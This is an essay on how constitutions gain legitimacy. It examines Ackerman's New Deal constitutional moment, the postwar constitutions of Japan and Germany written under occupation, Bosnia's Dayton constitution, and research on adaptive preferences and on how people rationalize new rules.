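Roosevelt's election in 1932, during the Great Depression, signalled a new programme, which Congress enacted. The Supreme Court resisted. It had long treated freedom of contract as a constitutional right, most famously in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In May 1935 it unanimously struck down the law under which industries adopted codes on wages and prices. In January 1936 it rejected Roosevelt's farm programme 6–3, and in June it struck down New York's minimum wage for women 5–4. Roosevelt said the Court had created a "no-man's-land" in which neither the states nor the federal government could act.

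In November 1936 Roosevelt won 61 per cent of the vote and carried every state except Maine and Vermont. Ackerman calls this the triggering election, because Roosevelt could now claim a mandate against the Court. On 5 February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for every justice over seventy who didn't retire, up to six. Congress could enlarge the Court by ordinary statute.

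The Court retreated that spring. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by five votes to four and overruled a 1923 precedent. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted to strike down a similar New York law the previous June, joined the majority. By the end of May the Court had also upheld federal laws on trade unions and social security. Ackerman argues that this retreat made a formal amendment unnecessary, which is why the New Deal added no text to the Constitution.

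By the 1940 election, Roosevelt had filled five of the nine seats on the Supreme Court as vacancies arose. In *For the Symposium on Bruce Ackerman, We The People, Volume Three*, Ackerman (2014) writes that Roosevelt's Republican opponent, Wendell Willkie, promised not to appoint more New Deal justices. Ackerman thinks Willkie's defeat confirmed the new order.

Ackerman thinks the old Court had a plausible reading of the Constitution as it then stood, and that the New Deal was unconstitutional until the voters changed the Constitution. In his theory, their approval authorized the new powers from then on and didn't need to make earlier measures lawful retroactively.

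### A vote cast in December

The timing casts some doubt on the claim that the justices gave way because Roosevelt threatened to pack the Court. If they did give way for that reason, their retreat looks more like surrender than respect for a popular decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 1936 | The Court strikes down New York's minimum wage, 5–4, with Roberts in the majority |
| 3 November 1936 | Roosevelt wins re-election |
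| 19 December 1936 | The justices vote privately on *Parrish* and split 4–4, with Roberts in favour of the law |
| 5 February 1937 | Roosevelt announces the court-packing plan |
| 29 March 1937 | The Court announces its decision in *Parrish* |
| 12 April 1937 | The Court upholds the National Labor Relations Act, 5–4 |
| 24 May 1937 | The Court upholds the Social Security Act |
| 22 July 1937 | The Senate sends the plan back to committee, 70–20 |

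Roberts described the December vote in a memorandum that Justice Felix Frankfurter published in 1955. Justice Harlan Stone missed the vote through illness, but he had dissented in June and was certain to support the law. Roberts had therefore cast the deciding vote about seven weeks before Roosevelt announced his plan. He explained that New York's lawyers hadn't asked the Court to overrule the 1923 precedent, only to treat their case as different from it.

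The legal scholar Barry Cushman attributes the change mainly to legal development that began well before 1937. Roberts had written a 1934 opinion that let New York fix the price of milk. The historian William Leuchtenburg puts more weight on political pressure. Kalman, in *Law, Politics, and the New Deal(s)*, sides with Leuchtenburg, though she no longer finds the rival account implausible.

The December vote came after the election, so Roosevelt's victory could have influenced Roberts even if the plan didn't. Kalman once doubted this, because the Democrats had also won heavily in 1934 and the Court soon began striking down their laws. But some justices may have thought Roosevelt's support was fading. The day before the 1936 election, Justice Willis Van Devanter expected a close result.

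Even before Roosevelt announced his plan, the justices also had reason to know that he might pack the Court. Leuchtenburg shows in *When the People Spoke, What Did They Say?* that newspapers and Republican speakers predicted it throughout 1936. Members of Congress introduced more than a hundred measures to curb the Court that year, including one to enlarge it to fifteen. In 1954 Roberts told a Senate committee that he had been "fully conscious" of the strain and threat the plan created.

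The evidence shows that the announcement of the plan did not change Roberts's vote in *Parrish*, but it leaves more doubt about whether the plan influenced later decisions. Lawyers argued the labour case five days after the announcement, and that decision mattered more for federal power because *Parrish* concerned a state law.

Ackerman says he could "not care less" whether law or politics moved the justices, because everyone could see what their new opinions meant. This is a fair reply if the voters had decided the question, since their decision wouldn't depend on why Roberts accepted it.

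Voters could choose Roosevelt's opponent without penalty, whereas during Reconstruction a state that refused to ratify stayed under military rule. The Senate was also free to refuse Roosevelt. It blocked his court-packing plan even though Democrats held more than three-quarters of its seats, so he had to keep his programme without the measure he had chosen to protect it.

### What the voters knew

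Roosevelt never mentioned the Court in his 1936 campaign. At the end of May 1935 he had complained of a "horse-and-buggy definition of interstate commerce", and the newspapers reacted with such hostility that he said almost nothing about the Court for the next year. The Democratic platform supported a "clarifying amendment" only if ordinary laws couldn't solve the problem. Klarman (1992), in *Constitutional Fact/Constitutional Fiction*, regards Roosevelt's silence as perhaps the biggest problem for Ackerman's reading of the election.

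Ackerman replies that Roosevelt's opponents warned the voters. The Republican candidate, Alf Landon, asked at a rally in Madison Square Garden whether Roosevelt would seek an amendment or tamper with the Court, and the crowd joined in his refrain, "The answer is: no one can be sure." Former president Herbert Hoover raised the same question, and William Randolph Hearst's newspapers predicted that Roosevelt would pack the Court.

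Roosevelt's interior secretary, Harold Ickes, made a similar argument in February 1937. He told a Republican editor that the editor's party was estopped from saying that nobody had raised the question, because Republicans had raised it constantly and the people had given their verdict. But estoppel holds people to an impression they gave, and Roosevelt himself had given the impression that he would leave the Court alone. A voter could also reasonably discount Landon's warnings, since Landon told audiences that Social Security would require workers to wear identification tags around their necks and that Roosevelt's policies would lead to the guillotine.

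Polls from around the time of the election suggest that people wanted the New Deal and wanted to keep the Court as it was. Sixty-eight per cent favoured compulsory old-age insurance, and 80 per cent of Democrats wanted the Court to be more liberal in reviewing New Deal laws. But 59 per cent of the public opposed limiting the Court's power to strike down acts of Congress. When George Gallup asked people to name the most vital issue facing the country, neither the Court nor the Constitution was among the nine most common answers.

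Leuchtenburg searched hundreds of collections of papers and found no letter whose writer thought the voters were amending the Constitution. He concludes that the voters knowingly endorsed a much larger role for government but did not amend the Constitution. That seems the best reading of the evidence, so the election meets the test of knowledge for the programmes but not for a change in the Constitution.

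In Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments*, the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that people can't make higher law unless they know they are doing it, and that schools teach that only the formal procedure changes the Constitution. Ackerman answers that few people remember their civics lessons and that formal amendments can pass almost unnoticed. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment, which banned poll taxes in federal elections, attracted little public attention before the states ratified it in 1964. The Voting Rights Act of 1965, an ordinary statute, followed televised police violence in Selma and a presidential address to 70 million viewers. This is a good argument against treating every formal amendment as the considered will of the people. Still, the legislators who ratified the Twenty-Fourth Amendment knew they were amending the Constitution, while almost nobody who voted in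 1936 thought they were doing that.

Kramer (1996), in *What's a Constitution for Anyway?*, also objects that nobody enacted the general principles Ackerman draws from the New Deal, or even debated them as such. Ackerman thinks a constitutional moment creates principles that judges should apply across all of constitutional law. He uses those of the New Deal to help justify the 1954 decision against school segregation and a 1965 decision protecting married couples' use of contraceptives. But a vote for old-age pensions in 1936 can't show what the voter thought about segregation or contraception.

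Sunstein's argument that judges can apply old words to new conditions would avoid the problem. By the 1930s, a strike at a Pennsylvania steelworks could affect the whole country, so upholding federal power over such a strike was a plausible interpretation of the power to regulate interstate commerce. If he is right, the New Deal needed no ratification. But judges would still decide how broadly the old words can be read, and Ackerman wanted to leave that to the people.

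### Criteria fitted to the cases

Critics also suspect that Ackerman chose his criteria to pick out the changes he already accepted. According to Kramer, Michael McConnell thinks as many as eleven episodes may meet the criteria, including the election of 1876 and the end of Reconstruction. Ackerman seems to answer that the public was less deeply engaged in the episodes he leaves out, but he has no precise measure of engagement.

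The theory has also changed. *Ackermania!* (Landry 1992) lists four stages from Ackerman's 1991 book, and that book placed the civil rights movement among changes with a "somewhat less sweeping impact". By 2007 the theory had five phases, and Ackerman later treated the civil rights era as a full act of popular sovereignty. He may have learned more, but a test gives weaker support to new cases if its author adjusts it as he adds them.

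Ackerman can cite failed attempts as evidence that the test excludes something. Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 signaled a new constitutional agenda, much as Roosevelt's had in 1932. But when Reagan nominated Robert Bork to the Supreme Court in 1987, Bork defended that agenda openly and the Senate rejected him. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, tried again in the 1990s by shutting down the government, but failed to win public support.

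These examples show that the theory can give a negative answer, though perhaps only in hindsight. Reagan carried 49 states in 1984. If the Senate had confirmed Bork and the Court had then overturned the New Deal decisions, that landslide would look very much like a triggering election.

### When the opposition returns to power

Landry doubts that long acquiescence could repair a change that lacked authority when it was made. But a party that wins the power to undo a change and keeps it does more than acquiesce. A party that has just won an election approves of its own programme, while its opponents have a reason to reverse it. If they win office and keep it anyway, that is better evidence that the public wants it.

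In 1953 the Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress for the first time in more than twenty years. They left the main New Deal programmes in place, and in 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower signed a law that extended Social Security to about ten million more people. He told his brother that any party that tried to abolish Social Security would disappear from American politics. His remark suggests he was responding partly to voters, which makes his acceptance of the programmes better evidence of what voters wanted.

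Willkie's defeat in 1940 is weak evidence that voters rejected the old constitutional order, because he accepted much of the New Deal, and the war in Europe and Roosevelt's bid for a third term drew attention away from the Court. It may be more significant that a Republican candidate had already accepted so much of the programme.

Ackerman gives the opposition's acceptance a similar role in the civil rights era. He argues that even Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964 was not enough to secure desegregation. Richard Nixon, a Republican, left the segregationist vote to George Wallace in 1968, and by the autumn of 1970 the Nixon administration had broken Southern resistance to desegregated schools.

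One weakness of this evidence is that the people who impose an order can make it hard to undo, and later support for it then fails the test of independence. Roosevelt reportedly insisted on financing pensions through payroll contributions so that no later politician could scrap them. By 1953 millions of workers had paid in, and even a voter who thought the scheme a mistake might have wanted the benefits she had paid for.

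The opposition party may also fail to represent the people the change harmed. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress from 1897 to 1911, but they let Southern states keep Black citizens from voting. Their acceptance of disenfranchisement, which they had once opposed, did nothing to make it legitimate, since the people with the strongest objection had no vote. Most Black Southerners still couldn't vote in 1936 or 1952, so even the New Deal had the approval of only part of the public.

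### The 2024 election

Some supporters of Donald Trump say that his 2024 victory opened a constitutional moment of this kind. *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* rejects the claim, mainly because he lacks the popular support that Roosevelt and Johnson had. Trump won just under half of the popular vote, and his party won 220 of the 435 House seats.

Trump's proposal is also less definite than Roosevelt's was in the 1930s. *Dualist Democracy and the Trump Administration* points out that Trump has reshaped the federal government's role without significant new legislation. Congress passed the main New Deal programmes as statutes, which gave voters something specific to accept or reject. Trump also disavowed Project 2025, a conservative plan for government that his critics regard as his real agenda. If they are right, his voters didn't know what they were approving, but the same objection would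 also apply to Roosevelt's silence about the Court.

Judges have resisted parts of Trump's programme. *Dualist Democracy and the Trump Administration* gives the example of Judge Harvie Wilkinson's opinion in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whose return a lower court had ordered. On Ackerman's theory, such resistance is compatible with a constitutional moment, because voters learn from it that a basic question is at stake. But they must then return the movement to power with that question before them, and there has been no presidential election since 2024.

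At most, the 2024 election resembles those of 1932 or 1980, after which a president announced a new direction that voters might later confirm or reject. In *Rot and Renewal*, which concerns the 2020 election, the legal scholar Jack Balkin warns that people may recognize the end of a political era only years later. Under Ackerman's theory, a president who claims while in office that the people have already changed the Constitution is relying on approval that only later elections could give.

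## Constitutions written under occupation

People who think that later acceptance can make up for imposition often cite the constitutions of Japan and West Germany. Staff of the army that occupied Japan after its surrender in August 1945 drafted most of its constitution, and the Japanese could not vote that army out. Japan has never amended the document. German politicians wrote West Germany's constitution under Allied supervision, and it now governs the whole of Germany.

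### One week in February 1946

The Potsdam Declaration, which set out the Allies' surrender terms, called for a government that reflected the will of the Japanese people. In October 1945 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, told the prime minister to reform the Meiji constitution of 1889, under which the emperor was sovereign. Joji Matsumoto, a professor of commercial law, led the drafting, and his draft left the emperor sovereign. It caused an outcry when the press obtained it in early February 1946.

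MacArthur rejected the draft too. On 3 February, according to *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?*, he ordered his own staff to write a constitution based on three provisions he had drawn up himself. He gave them a week. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (2008), attribute the hurry to the Far Eastern Commission, a body of Allied governments that claimed authority over the constitution. Some of its members wanted to punish the emperor. MacArthur wanted to keep him on the throne, and needed a text that looked Japanese before the commission could intervene.

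MacArthur's officers handed the English draft to shocked Japanese ministers, who soon learned that they would have to justify any change to it. The Japan scholars Hook and McCormack call this "a virtual ultimatum". The ministers won a second chamber of parliament and removed an article that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land. MacArthur even credited the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, with the idea for Article 9, in which Japan renounces war and promises never to maintain armed forces. But the ministers could not keep the emperor sovereign, and if they had refused the whole draft, the commission might have imposed something harsher and hanged the emperor.

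Both sides then pretended that the draft was Japanese. The government presented it as an amendment to the Meiji constitution, so it needed a two-thirds vote in each house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Voters had elected a new lower house in April 1946, after the occupiers had barred many prewar politicians from office. Women voted for the first time. The Allies described that election as a kind of referendum on the constitution, though few candidates seem to have discussed it. The Diet debated the text vigorously over the summer, made minor changes and passed it. It took effect in May 1947.

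Lawyers still had to explain how an emperor's constitution could transfer sovereignty to the people through its own amendment procedure. *Legislative Process* describes one answer, the "August Revolution" theory, which holds that the people became sovereign when Japan accepted the Potsdam terms in August 1945. The theory avoids the puzzle, but only by tracing the people's sovereignty to a demand from the Allies.

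### Forced on the leaders, welcomed by the public

Law (2013), in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, argues that MacArthur forced the constitution on Japan's leaders but not on its people. The leaders wanted to keep the old order, but the public had lost faith in them and wanted reform. MacArthur gave voters roughly what they wanted by bypassing the politicians who opposed reform. In *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution*, Law adds that polls before and after adoption showed support for a symbolic emperor, a stronger Diet and better protection of rights, none of which Matsumoto's draft offered.

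The most cited poll on the draft constitution appeared in the *Mainichi* newspaper in May 1946. Eighty-five per cent of respondents supported making the emperor a symbol, 70 per cent thought an article renouncing war was necessary, and 65 per cent supported the section on rights and duties. But *Constitutional stability in japan not due to popular approval* (Yokodaido, 2019) reports the political scientist Shiro Sakaiya's finding that the sample was badly skewed. Of its 2,000 respondents, 39 per cent were university graduates, only 13 per cent women and 6 per cent farmers.

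Critics also question the approval of both the public and the Diet because the occupation restricted free speech. Censors suppressed references to the American role in the drafting, so most poll respondents would have thought they were judging their own government's proposal, and they had heard little criticism of it. Officials promoted the constitution after the Diet passed it, and the National Diet Library's *Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan* lists a February 1947 occupation memorandum on how to publicize it.

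The censorship weakens the claim of popular consent more than the claim that people liked the contents. People could read the draft and knew what it would do to the emperor. The outcry over Matsumoto's draft also came before anyone outside MacArthur's headquarters and the cabinet had seen the American one, so publicity for the American draft can't explain the outcry. But respondents could hardly agree to let foreign officers write their constitution if they didn't know this had happened.

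Law doubts that "imposed" is a useful word, because every constitution has winners and losers and some coercion behind it. That is true, but people can get a constitution they wanted without having been asked. If Law is right about public opinion, the Japanese endorsed the constitution from the start, but they did not authorize it, since the Diet that voted for the text was not free to reject its main principles.

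### The review that nobody held

In October 1946 the Far Eastern Commission decided that it and the Diet should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect. MacArthur (1947) told Shidehara's successor, Shigeru Yoshida, about the decision in *Letter from Douglas MacArthur to Prime Minister dated 3 January 1947*. He wrote that the Allies might also require a referendum, so that there would be "no future doubt" that the constitution expressed the people's free will. Yoshida replied in one sentence that he had noted the letter's contents, and the government never revised the constitution.

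Law counts this in the constitution's favour, because Yoshida said a referendum was pointless when public opinion was "diametrically opposed" to any revision. Yoshida may well have been right. But the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan* records that the commission did not announce its decision until March 1948, less than two months before the review period began. MacArthur's letter left the choice of a referendum to the Allies, and the whole review period fell within the occupation, which lasted until 1952. The Japanese government kept quiet without asking its people, as Siam's did when it received the French map.

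### Eighty years without an amendment

Under Article 96, the Diet can propose an amendment if two-thirds of all members of each house agree, and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. The Diet has never proposed one. Law thinks this is because the Japanese have preferred not to tamper with a document that brought them decades of peace and prosperity. He cites polls in which only a quarter to a third of the public wanted to revise Article 9.

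Yokodaido disagrees, writing that a majority has always favoured amending the constitution. He relies on Sakaiya's study of more than 1,200 polls taken between 1945 and 2016, which found that the Japanese had never regarded the constitution as untouchable. Much of the conflict with Law's figures probably comes from the poll questions. Newspapers usually ask whether the constitution needs revising, without naming an article, so someone who wants to add a right to privacy can answer yes and still oppose any change to Article 9.

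Yokodaido also points out that governments could usually get what they wanted without amending the constitution. Japan built up its Self-Defense Forces while Article 9 stayed the same, and its courts seldom intervened. In a 1969 survey of public law scholars, 70 per cent of those who replied thought the forces were unconstitutional. Law himself accepts that interpretation and non-enforcement have changed much of the constitution. It is therefore hard to treat the lack of amendments as approval of the text, since the Japanese have lived with forces that many of their own legal scholars thought the text forbade.

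Elkins and colleagues explain the stability of Japan's constitution mainly by political stalemate. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the time since 1955, wanted to revise the constitution, but the Socialists held enough seats to block it. The Socialists wanted to protect Article 9 and lacked the votes for changes of their own. Each side therefore did better under the existing bargain than it could expect from reopening it. Such a stalemate can keep a constitution in force for decades even if neither side ever consented to it.

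The threshold in the Diet isn't the whole explanation, because parties that favoured revision held two-thirds of both houses between 2016 and 2019 and still proposed nothing. They disagreed about what to change, and they had reason to fear losing a referendum. This supports Law's view that the need for popular approval has restrained the LDP.

The LDP won two-thirds of Japan's lower house by itself in February 2026, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal to amend the constitution in sight by her party's convention in February 2027. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) explains that this will be difficult because her coalition has no majority in the upper house and its two parties disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the present wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation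 Party would delete the ban on "war potential" and establish a national defence force.

Sakaiya (2026) warns in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that support for Takaichi and her party doesn't necessarily mean support for constitutional revision. Voters broadly favour her defence buildup but disagree with her party about the need to amend Article 9. Her victory is therefore weak evidence of a mandate for constitutional change. Roosevelt's victory in 1936 was weak evidence for much the same reason.

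According to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), an LDP lawmaker called it "extremely abnormal" that the people had never had a say on whether the constitution needs revising. He wanted an amendment, but his complaint is fair however the public would vote. A referendum would be the first time the Japanese had voted directly on any part of their constitution. Rejecting the change would be clearer evidence that they preferred the existing text than eighty years without a referendum.

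### Germany's provisional constitution

In July 1948 the United States, Britain and France proposed that the states in their occupation zones elect an assembly to write a constitution for a West German state. *Perspectives on Post-Conflict Constitutionalism* (Preuss 2006) describes how the states' prime ministers refused because they feared that a separate constitution would make the division of Germany permanent.

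The two sides compromised on a Parliamentary Council whose members the state parliaments elected. The Council called the document it wrote a "Basic Law" and decided against a referendum, both to show that the document was provisional. The Allies kept a veto over the draft and gave the final authorization. Every state parliament except Bavaria's then approved it. Bavaria wanted more power for the states, but the Basic Law took effect there too in May 1949.

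The Allies had asked for a more democratic procedure than the Germans were willing to use. Preuss calls the lack of a popular vote the Basic Law's only "blemish", but thinks Germans might have resented the result as foreign if the Allies had insisted on one. He accepts that, by today's standard of self-determination, the Allies imposed the Basic Law, but he thinks "imposed" fits badly because elected Germans wrote the text and the population didn't reject its rules.

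The final article, Article 146, provided that the Basic Law would lapse once the German people had freely adopted a constitution. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, Germans could write a new constitution together, or East Germany could join the existing state under Article 23, which was much quicker. East Germany's freely elected parliament voted for accession in August 1990 by 294 to 62, and it joined on 3 October. Preuss writes that only politically marginal groups called on the united people to exercise their power to make a constitution.

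This is better evidence of acceptance than Japan's lack of amendments, because there was a real alternative while people were arguing about the country's future. But it falls short of ratification, because East Germans were choosing unity and the West German currency at least as much as a constitution, and West Germans had no vote on the question.

### Pride and prosperity

West Germans didn't take to their new state at once. When pollsters asked in 1951 when in the twentieth century Germany had been best off, about 40 per cent chose the prewar Nazi years and only 2 per cent chose the present. In 1959 the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked West Germans what made them proud of their country. Seven per cent mentioned their political institutions, and 33 per cent mentioned the economy. By 1978 the share mentioning political institutions had risen to about 30 per cent.

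Acceptance seems to have depended heavily on prosperity at first. But pride in the institutions seems to have kept growing after the economy slowed in 1973, so prosperity was probably not the whole explanation. Economic growth may have given the Basic Law time to win people over in other ways, for example by letting a government lose an election and leave office peacefully. Habit very likely played a part too, since by 1978 many adults had known no other system.

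Japanese polls show a similar pattern. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *What is the True Value of the Constitution of Japan?*, 73 per cent of people in 2017 thought pacifism had become established in Japan, up from 58 per cent in 1974, even though the economy had been weak since the early 1990s. Eighty-two per cent were proud of the pacifist constitution. But only 51 per cent could identify which three of six listed topics the constitution covered, up from 35 per cent in 1974. Many people were therefore proud of a document they knew little about, so their pride is better evidence of endorsement than of informed consent.

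### Dayton

In November 1995 the leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia negotiated an end to the Bosnian war at an American air base in Dayton, Ohio. Bosnia's constitution is an annex to that agreement. It divides the country into two largely self-governing entities and shares the main offices among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, whom its preamble calls "constituent peoples". In *Avoidance of Constitutional Imposition and Democratic Constituent Power in Divided, Conflict-Ridden Societies*, Stratilatis (2018) treats it as an imposed constitution because the negotiators enacted it behind closed doors, without those peoples' participation. He notes that the legislatures of the two entities approved it, much as West Germany's state parliaments approved the Basic Law.

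Bosnia's constitution has not won the acceptance that Germany's did. Many Bosniaks want a stronger central state, many Croats want an entity of their own, and Serb leaders have repeatedly threatened to secede. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that the constitution discriminates against Jews and Roma, who cannot stand for the three-member presidency. Parliament amended the constitution only once in its first thirty years, to settle the status of one small district.

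Bosnia's constitution has lasted with few amendments because each group can block the changes the others want, so its long life does not prove that people accept it. Outside enforcement may have worsened the deadlock. From 1997 an international official, the High Representative, could impose laws and dismiss elected politicians, which gave local leaders less reason to compromise. Elkins and colleagues describe the same problem in Cuba after 1902, where each faction hoped the United States would intervene on its side.

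### Judging from the survivors

*Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) identifies 107 military occupations since 1816, 26 of which led to a total of 42 new constitutions. These constitutions had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. The figure falls to only five years if the time under occupation is excluded. Half of the constitutions that outlived the occupation were gone within two years of its end. Poland's 1952 constitution, which the paper counts as a product of Soviet occupation, lasted 40 years but only three after the occupation ended.

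American officials cited Germany and Japan as precedents when they occupied Iraq in 2003. Both cases were famous because they had succeeded, and both countries had advantages that many occupied countries lack. Japan had a well-established state, a population that mostly thought of itself as one nation, and some experience of democracy in the 1920s. Its new constitution was also less foreign than it looked, since the set of rights it covers is closer to that of the Meiji constitution than to that of any other constitution then in force. Any assessment of what occupiers can achieve should also include Haiti, where the two constitutions written under American occupation lasted 14 years and three years.

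The data also have problems. The list of 42 constitutions leaves out West Germany's and Bosnia's, and it includes some adopted within three years of an occupation's end. One of these is France's 1946 constitution, which an elected assembly wrote after the Germans had left. Two of the five constitutions that lasted at least 50 years, Italy's of 1947 and Mexico's of 1867, also date from after the occupiers left.

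The short average life of occupation constitutions doesn't prove that imposition shortens it. Most occupied countries have just lost a war, and defeat raises the chance of a new constitution by about 50 per cent whether or not an occupation follows. To separate the two effects, one would have to impose a constitution on some countries and let similar countries choose the same one.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

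*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which people in groups of four played a game in pairs. Each player could cooperate or act selfishly. A player always earned more by acting selfishly, but both players earned more if both cooperated than if both acted selfishly. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who took advantage of a cooperative partner. With the fine, anyone who expected their partner to cooperate could expect to earn more by cooperating too.

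The computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it didn't, it also decided at random whether the group would have the fine. Groups that vote for a fine contain more people who favour it, so comparing whole groups would have been misleading. The researchers instead used the voting records to compare people who voted for the fine and won it with people who voted for it and had it imposed. In the next round, roughly 80 per cent of those who won the vote cooperated, against roughly 60 per cent of those who had the fine imposed.

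A follow-up paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result in the same data with a different method. It found no such effect in a second experiment, in which people's pay for a task didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps voting for a rule helps mainly by leading people to expect each other to cooperate. That would matter for constitutions, because citizens are more likely to resist a government that breaks the rules if they expect others to join them.

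The experiment also weakens one reading of Law's argument. Even if most Japanese wanted what the Americans wrote, it could still have mattered that they didn't choose it, since people in the laboratory cooperated less under a rule they had voted for when the computer imposed it than when their votes decided it. But unlike an occupying power, the computer couldn't use force and had no interest in the outcome, and the players lived with the rule for only minutes. Nobody voted again after living under an imposed rule, so the experiment can't show whether later ratification would raise cooperation to the level seen under a chosen rule. It also measured behaviour, which gives some indication of whether a constitution will work but can't establish whether anyone had a right to impose it.

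### Does an unused power to amend amount to consent?

Law argues that where the people truly hold power, they "can and will" eventually change a constitution they don't support. This argument is better than Locke's argument from residence, because a person who objects to a government by emigrating loses her home, while a person who votes for a party that promises to amend the constitution gives up almost nothing.

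Leaving an imposed constitution unamended still doesn't meet the conditions that made the board members' silence count as consent. Nobody has asked the Japanese whether they accept their constitution, and they can't raise the question themselves, because only the Diet can propose an amendment. Japan had no law on how to hold a referendum on amendments until 2007. Just over a third of either house can block a proposal, so the lack of amendments may reflect the wishes of a minority. Germany's Basic Law forbids amending some principles, so leaving those unchanged is no sign of consent.

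An unused power to amend is good evidence that no large and determined majority has wanted to be rid of the constitution for long. The evidence is stronger where such a majority could have acted more easily, so it is fairly strong in Japan and close to worthless in Bosnia. It suggests that people have acquiesced, and perhaps that the order is tolerable, but it does not show consent, because people must be asked before they can consent.

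Fourteen American states ask their voters at fixed intervals, usually every twenty years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. New Yorkers voted no by a large majority in 2017. Some of them probably disliked the constitution but feared that a convention would make it worse. Still, they knew the question and when they had to answer it, and they could have voted yes without penalty. Japan could have had a similar vote if the Allies' review of its constitution had taken place after the occupation ended, with a referendum guaranteed.

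## Approval that adapts to a lack of alternatives

Even a free vote to keep a constitution doesn't show why people approve of it. Most Japanese and Germans have lived under only one constitution. They may approve of it because it has served them well, or they may have stopped wanting anything it doesn't offer. The second would be an adaptive preference, which forms because the alternatives were missing or out of reach.

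### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from a fox who doesn't want them does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach.

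LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster described a narrow process, in which people unconsciously relieve the pain of wanting something they can't have by no longer wanting it.

The fox could also lose interest in grapes deliberately. He might decide that longing makes him miserable and train himself to enjoy mushrooms, much as Stoics and Buddhists advise. Elster calls this character planning. Or he might eat a fallen grape and find that it really was sour. A poll could not distinguish either case from that of a fox who lost interest without meaning to, because the answers would be the same.

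Elster thought that learning is hard to reverse, whereas adaptation tends to reverse when the options come back. A fox who stopped wanting grapes because he couldn't reach them will probably want them again if someone lowers the vine, but a fox who tasted one and disliked it won't. Checking for false beliefs is a less reliable way to detect adaptation, because a fox can lose his appetite for sweet grapes without believing they are sour. Similarly, a dictator's subject may wrongly think that elections cause famines, or she may just have no interest in politics.

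### Contentment among deprived people

The economist Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen had good reason to think the widows were at least as badly off, and concluded that they had stopped seeing their health as something to complain about. He later compared Indian states and found that people in Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less.

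The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

These examples are persuasive because we can measure nutrition and lifespan without asking anyone how content they are. People disagree much more about what makes a constitution good, so a critic who calls its supporters' approval adaptive may simply be disagreeing with them.

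Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against using the label "adaptive preference" too freely, because deprived people often make sensible bargains in bad circumstances. A wife who eats last so that her in-laws will keep supporting her may know that she is hungry. Outsiders should therefore ask about her reasons before deciding that she can't judge her own interests. Similarly, a man who praises the regime to keep his job hasn't adapted his preferences, and his praise is no evidence of what he thinks.

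Elizabeth Barnes points out that non-disabled people tend to explain away disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptive. One could explain away a gay man's contentment the same way, by saying that he had made the best of not being straight. The explanation seems convincing only to someone who already thinks the condition is bad, so it cannot show that the condition is bad. That seems right, and it also applies to critics of imposed settlements, who need either evidence about how people came to approve of the settlement or a separate reason to think it is bad.

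### Before and after a rule takes effect

Psychologists have tried to observe this adjustment as it happens. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared people's attitudes just before and just after a change they expected.

Her first study concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. She surveyed 29 residents the day before it took effect and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The later group found the ban less inconvenient and saw it as less of a threat to people's rights.

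She then asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where smoking was about to be banned. She asked 127 of them again two days before the ban, and another 121 two days after it. Those she asked before the ban gave much the same answers as the first time. Those she asked afterwards said they had smoked less in those places than they had first reported, perhaps because remembering it that way made the law easier to bear.

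Laurin published the design and analysis plan for her third study in advance. She asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after his inauguration. After he took office, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that this held even for people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration. It also held for people who said they had learned nothing new about him.

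The Trump study is the best of the three because it followed the same people over time and tried to rule out learning as an explanation. But the two-to-one figure doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much opinions would have shifted in an ordinary week of news. The San Francisco samples were tiny, and the Ontario study measured memory rather than approval. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

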